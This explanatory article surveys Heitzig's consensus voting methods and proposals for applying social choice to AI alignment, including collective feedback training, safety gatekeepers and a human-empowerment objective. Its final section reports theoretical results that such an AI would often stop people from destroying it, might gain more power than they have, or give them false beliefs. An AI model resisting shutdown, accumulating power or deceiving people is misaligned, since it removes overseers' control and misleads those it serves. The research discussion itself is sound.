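Participants in vodle can add options until the deadline, but nobody can change or delete one. In *Announcing vodle, a web app for consensus-aiming collective decisions*, Heitzig explains that anyone who sees the group splitting into camps has a reason to propose a compromise that both sides would want to approve. The proofs and simulations assume a fixed list of options, so they do not show how well adding compromises works.

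A group can also use vodle to divide a budget. Each option then receives a share of the money instead of a chance of winning. In the partial consensus on Y, for instance, Y would get 80% of the budget and X3 20%. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that countries could allocate parliamentary seats to parties in the same way. They expect this to produce less fragmented parliaments than existing proportional systems, because voters could pool their shares behind parties with broad appeal.

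The vodle app is free and open-source but unfinished. On the project's code page, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research describes the current version as a way to attract contributors and testers, and lists the first stable release as still to come. On the vodle website, the institute credits a small team of scientists and volunteers and says they cannot afford much server time. A version for workshop moderators is only a proposal. The institute asks for help on both pages, and neither page mentions a group that has used vodle to make a real decision.

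## The case for using these methods to set AI goals, and the objections

Heitzig has made several proposals for how AI systems should take account of conflicting human values. They draw on the same ideas as the voting methods, but none uses MaxParC or the Nash Lottery, so any case for setting AI goals with those two methods has to be inferred from the voting work.

### The position paper of 2024

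Conitzer, Heitzig and Wesley Holliday organised a workshop on social choice and AI safety in Berkeley in December 2023 (Conitzer 2024). It led to the position paper by Conitzer and eleven co-authors, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They propose two designs.

Reinforcement learning from collective human feedback keeps the usual training process but adds an explicit rule for combining opinions. In one version, a jury ranks the possible answers to each prompt, instead of a single annotator. The developers choose a rule to merge these rankings into one, and train the reward model on the merged ranking. In another version, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. They use it to predict ratings for a representative sample of the stakeholders, meaning everyone the AI system affects, and combine those ratings into a single reward.

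The other design simulates a collective decision by computing a vote from a model's predictions of how stakeholders would rate the options. Developers can use the winning answers as training examples. More radically, they can skip this training and have the system hold a simulated vote for each prompt. It would generate many candidate answers, predict how a representative sample of stakeholders would rate each one, and return the winner.

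Conitzer and colleagues allow for a probabilistic rule in this live version. They point out that language models already respond partly at random, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question leaves out considerations on one side. The rule could also choose several winners, and the system could then list three typical answers. They do not recommend a particular rule, and they do not mention MaxParC or Heitzig's voting papers.

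### Choosing for those who cannot vote

Heitzig has also suggested using the benchmark lottery to decide on behalf of future people and other species. Heitzig calls the idea highly speculative, and it does not concern AI. Suppose the present generation is deciding whether to colonise space. Each participant lists the beings who might exist as a result, gives them moral weights, and imagines which option each would want. The group averages these estimates, giving more weight to those that are more precise and more independent, and uses the averages as the probabilities of a benchmark lottery. It then estimates what share of the stakeholders would prefer each option to this lottery, and carries out the option with the largest share.

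Heitzig and Simmons used the same criterion to identify compromises in their 2012 simulations. It favours broad agreement but does not give proportional power. In the earlier example with factions of 55, 25 and 20, everyone prefers Z to the benchmark lottery, so Z wins. If Z is not available, Y wins because 80 voters prefer it to the lottery, and the other 20 lose the 20% chance the lottery gave them. If neither Y nor Z is available, X1 wins with the support of the 55, as it would under majority rule. Heitzig does not want to use the lottery itself to decide, because it ignores compromises and could leave some beings much worse off than others.

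### Safety limits for a gatekeeper

In January 2024, Heitzig told the workshop's mailing list about a possible source of funding for safety work beyond reinforcement learning from human feedback (Heitzig 2024, *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*). ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), a British public funding body, later funded a project led by Markus Brill, whom it lists at the University of Warwick. The team, which includes Heitzig and Holliday, wants to combine people's views on acceptable risks into safety specifications for a "gatekeeper AI", which would limit the dangers posed by AI agents.

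In its call for proposals, ARIA (2024) planned to provide £3.4 million for two to six teams, with projects starting in March 2025 and lasting up to 18 months. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has since cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose system, for which it had planned to award £18 million. Brill's team may therefore be writing specifications for a gatekeeper that nobody will build as originally planned. One result of the project is *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent that acknowledges ARIA's funding.

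*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) shows what combining safety requirements involves, using the example of a system that filters job applications. Stakeholders might accept the system only if its bias is low enough, so they have to agree on what to measure and how much is acceptable. The paper suggests choosing the measures with voting rules that select several winners, and setting each limit at the median of the proposed limits, because extreme proposals have little effect on a median. How to choose measures and limits together, with guarantees of fairness, is an open problem. Using the median leaves minorities without power, since any majority that proposes the same limit gets it.

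*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) is closer to Heitzig's voting methods. It describes a way to find a mixture of systems that every stakeholder accepts, using as few accept-or-reject questions as possible. For example, a company might send 90% of its traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback. If the riskier model fails in 1% of cases and the fallback never does, the mixture fails in 0.9%, which may satisfy a safety team whose limit is 0.95%. But this works only if the stakeholders' limits apply to averages. A stakeholder who rules out the riskier model altogether would reject any mixture containing it.

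Heitzig also sees a role for collective judgement in limiting what an artificial general intelligence does. In Heitzig's view, such a system gets its goals from tasks set by authorised people, and conflicts between its goals are ultimately conflicts between humans. It should refuse a task such as making a trillion paperclips, because this would probably interfere with other people's goals. Heitzig suggests that something like a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems.

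### Fitting the voting methods to AI

Lotteries suit an AI system best when it can draw a new answer each time. If 1,000 people ask a contested question and the system uses the benchmark lottery from the example, about 550 get the answer favoured by the largest faction, 250 get the second-largest faction's answer and 200 get the smallest's, in proportion to the factions' sizes. If developers use the lottery to set a goal only once, there is a 20% chance that the smallest faction's goal governs everyone, with no later draws to make up for it. Developers could divide some goals between factions, as vodle can divide a budget, but not all of them.

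On many questions, an AI system could give each user an answer that suits them. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that adapt a model to individual users, though they warn that this can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. A collective rule is more necessary where the answer one person gets affects other people.

The Nash Lottery takes ordinary ratings, so a model that predicts ratings could supply them, provided a predicted zero means the same as a zero on a ballot. In the example, voters rate their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, and the formula gives the three factions' favourites 55%, 25% and 20% of the probability. Adding 1 to every rating changes nobody's preferences, but it gives all the probability to X1, the majority's favourite. The sum that the lottery maximises is then highest with X1 at 100%, because at that point a little more probability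 for X1 adds to the sum at a rate of 55/2, or 27.5, compared with 25 for X2 and 20 for X3.

This matters because standard reward models learn only the differences between the scores of answers, so the position of zero is arbitrary. Simple comparisons have another limitation. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's values together, as the Nash Lottery in effect does, favours the equal result. With only one comparison per annotator, it is impossible to tell which answer this kind of objective should favour, though two can be enough under certain assumptions.

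MaxParC needs still more information, because its ratings are conditional promises to approve an option, not predictions of how much a voter would value it. Suppose Z is worth only 0.3 to everyone, and a developer therefore sets each voter's willingness to approve it at 30. Nobody refuses Z, so all 100 simulated voters approve it and it wins for certain. The 55 get 0.3, although the benchmark lottery would have given them 0.55.

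A developer could instead calculate the ratings with the cautious rule that Heitzig and Simmons suggest. Under this rule, voters accept only as many refusals as they can without ending up worse off than under the benchmark lottery. The 55 would then rate Z at 0, and Z would get no approvals. They would rate Y at about 39 and the 25 would rate it at about 72, so Y would win with probability 80% and X3 with 20%. The result is sensible, but the developer has chosen the voters' conditions for them.

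Simulating voters also removes much of the reason for using MaxParC, which is to give real people an incentive to compromise. Simulated voters do not free-ride unless someone programs them to. If the predictions are accurate, a developer can calculate a compromise directly. MaxParC would be more useful where people vote themselves, such as on the written principles that some developers use to train chatbots. Even there, it might not be popular, since only 32% of participants in the 2021 experiment chose it over Plurality Voting.

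### Extreme options and the power to threaten

Proportional power also gives extremists a share. If 1% of stakeholders want a chatbot to help people build weapons, a system that uses Random Ballot would help with about one such request in a hundred. Drawing a new ballot for each request makes this worse, because the system would help with about 10,000 of a million such requests.

Extremists can also use their share as a threat. Cederborg (2023) raised this objection in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which concerns a version of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. In this version, everyone's delegates negotiate as if a random draw would settle the vote. If a few fanatics want everyone else to suffer as much as possible, the other delegates agree to a lesser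 punishment to avoid even a small chance of that.

The objection also applies to Heitzig's methods, which Cederborg did not write about, because they use the same kind of fallback. Suppose one of a hundred voters is a fanatic. The others value being left alone at 0, a lesser punishment at −10 and the maximum punishment at −10,000. The benchmark lottery contains a 1% chance of the maximum punishment, so it is worth −100 to them. The fanatic values the same outcomes at 0, 50 and 100, so the lottery is worth 1 to the fanatic. All hundred voters prefer the lesser punishment to the lottery, so the lesser punishment counts as a potential consensus.

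The unanimity method of 2012 and MaxParC both have a stable outcome in which the lesser punishment wins for certain. The lesser punishment also wins for certain under the method for deciding on behalf of future beings, even without threats or negotiation, because all hundred prefer it to the benchmark lottery, while only 99 prefer being left alone to that lottery.

Heitzig and colleagues require that the options violate no basic rights, which would exclude both punishments and remove the threat. But this makes screening the options at least as important as the vote. In a chatbot that generates its own candidate answers, some other process would have to reject the dangerous ones first, and whoever designs that process would decide the most serious questions.

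Heitzig and his coauthors also recommend their methods for frequent, minor decisions, because a bad draw then does limited harm and other draws can make up for it. This is a good reason to consider lotteries for an AI system's everyday answers to contested questions, but also a reason not to use them to set the permanent goals of a very powerful system.

Cederborg instead suggests that the AI ignore a preference about another person unless it expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or that person agrees to let it count. Cederborg argues that without such a rule, an AI that does what a group wants gives individuals no meaningful control over what the group wants done to them. Majority rule has the same problem. A reviewer of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* quotes an acknowledgement, from a note on an online reference page about the proposal, that the random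 fallback gives such fanatics "an outsized and potentially fatal amount of power".

### Who chooses the rule, and who can manipulate it

No voting rule is morally neutral. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count elects C, instant-runoff voting elects A, and Ranked Pairs elects B. On the same ballots, Random Ballot would give A about a 35% chance of winning, B 39% and C 26%. Whoever chooses the rule therefore influences the result, and a vote on which rule to use would itself need a rule. Someone must also decide who counts as a stakeholder and whether everyone should count equally. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether people giving feedback to AI should always have equal weight, as voters are expected to have in elections.

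This is a serious objection to treating the outcome as simply "what people want", but it does not justify keeping current practice, which relies on an implicit rule. An explicit rule at least lets other people see and criticise the choice.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, also warns that people could bias the values of AI systems by manipulating society's combined values. Proportional rules make the gains from such manipulation less dramatic but more dependable. Under Random Ballot, winning over 5% of voters always adds five percentage points to an option's probability of being chosen. Under majority rule, it may gain nothing, or it may decide the outcome if the vote is close.

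Annotators can exaggerate as well. Conitzer and colleagues describe an annotator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, this annotator lowers the average from 5 to 4, while the median stays at 6. Simulated votes have no ballots to falsify, but a coordinated group could still supply false training data to the model that predicts its members' ratings. If the faction of 25 got the model to predict that both Y and Z were worthless to them, the cautious rule would give Z 75% and X2 25%, and the faction would get 0.85 instead of 0.8. MaxParC was designed to prevent this kind of free-riding.

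### Maximal lotteries

Another probabilistic rule, maximal lotteries, has become more prominent in research on language models. It gives each option a probability of winning, and such a set of probabilities is called a lottery. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it on average when one option is drawn from each and the option more people prefer wins.

The maximal lottery is a majoritarian method, and it uses chance for a different reason from Heitzig's methods. It spreads the probability over several options only when no option beats every other head to head, for example when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If one option does beat every other, the lottery gives it a probability of 100%. In the earlier example, that option is X1, because 55 voters prefer it to everything else. The other 45 voters get nothing, even though everyone likes Z.

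The practical advantage is that it needs only the comparisons developers already collect. Halpern and colleagues describe a training method called Nash learning from human feedback, in which a language model competes against versions of itself to produce the answers people prefer. Several newer training methods follow the same approach. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of this contest, and the method is unrelated to the Nash Lottery.)

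Maximal lotteries also have a mathematical guarantee. Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator makes one comparison and usually, but not always, picks the answer they value more. They then calculate the ratio of the highest average value a model could have achieved to the average value it does achieve. When annotators choose very consistently, the worst-case ratio for maximal lotteries is at most about half that of standard reward training without its usual limits, and no method can do substantially better with the same data. Because the guarantee concerns the average, it does not protect a minority.

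Both approaches must handle many near-identical answers, which language models produce easily. Adding near-copies of an option can change the winner under the Borda count. Exact copies do not affect a maximal lottery, though close ones can. Exact copies do not affect the Nash Lottery either, because voters who rate two copies equally care only about their combined probability.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues discusses maximal lotteries at length but mentions neither MaxParC nor the Nash Lottery. Its closest proposal to Random Ballot is to train several models, each matched to a different group of people, and pick one at random for each answer, which preserves the diversity of views over many uses. Even a fair rule for combining opinions may not produce a fair chatbot, because, as Halpern and colleagues also warn, strong training towards a single reward can concentrate a model's answers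 on majority views.

### Protecting people's power

Some of Heitzig's recent work does not start from people's stated preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Heitzig co-authored with many others, proposes aligning AI and institutions together using "thick models of value". In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an AI that tries to preserve and increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have, instead of trying to find out what they want. They argue that an approach based on values seems to require an even deeper understanding of the world.

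For each person, the AI considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates the chance that the person could achieve each one, counting later success for less. It combines these chances into a measure of power in bits. Someone who can reliably choose between two goals has 1 bit, and someone who can choose between four has 2. The AI then combines everyone's power as follows:

P(s) = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξIₕ(s))

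Here Iₕ(s) is person h's power when the world is in state s, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits of power each give a total of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is about −0.09. The formula protects the weakest even more than the Nash Lottery's sum of logarithms does.

Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who started with 1 bit can make up for it. With ξ = 10, this protection holds against gains to 1,023 people, but a large enough gain to 1,024 could outweigh the loss. Someone must choose ξ, which is also a moral choice about how to weigh people against one another. The approach avoids the fanatic's threat in its original form, because the AI doesn't give a goal more weight when someone holds it more intensely. Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to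 tend to avoid giving people the means to harm others.

In simple theoretical models, the AI would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, since people make mistakes. If people err 10% of the time and delays do little harm, it would typically ask once. It would usually let people pause it, but would often prevent them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose the power its help gives them.

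Heitzig and Potham say the AI might also gain more power than the people it helps, or give them false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. They say it is unclear whether these side effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased human power as the formula measures it. This argument depends on the formula capturing what matters about power, and Heitzig and Potham expect it to miss some important aspects. They therefore do not want the AI to maximise this measure fully, and they call for independent researchers to look for flaws in the whole approach. They also suggest a middle way in which the AI starts without knowing people's goals and gradually learns them. The more weight it gave to people's actual goals, the more it would again need a fair way to deal with conflicts between them.
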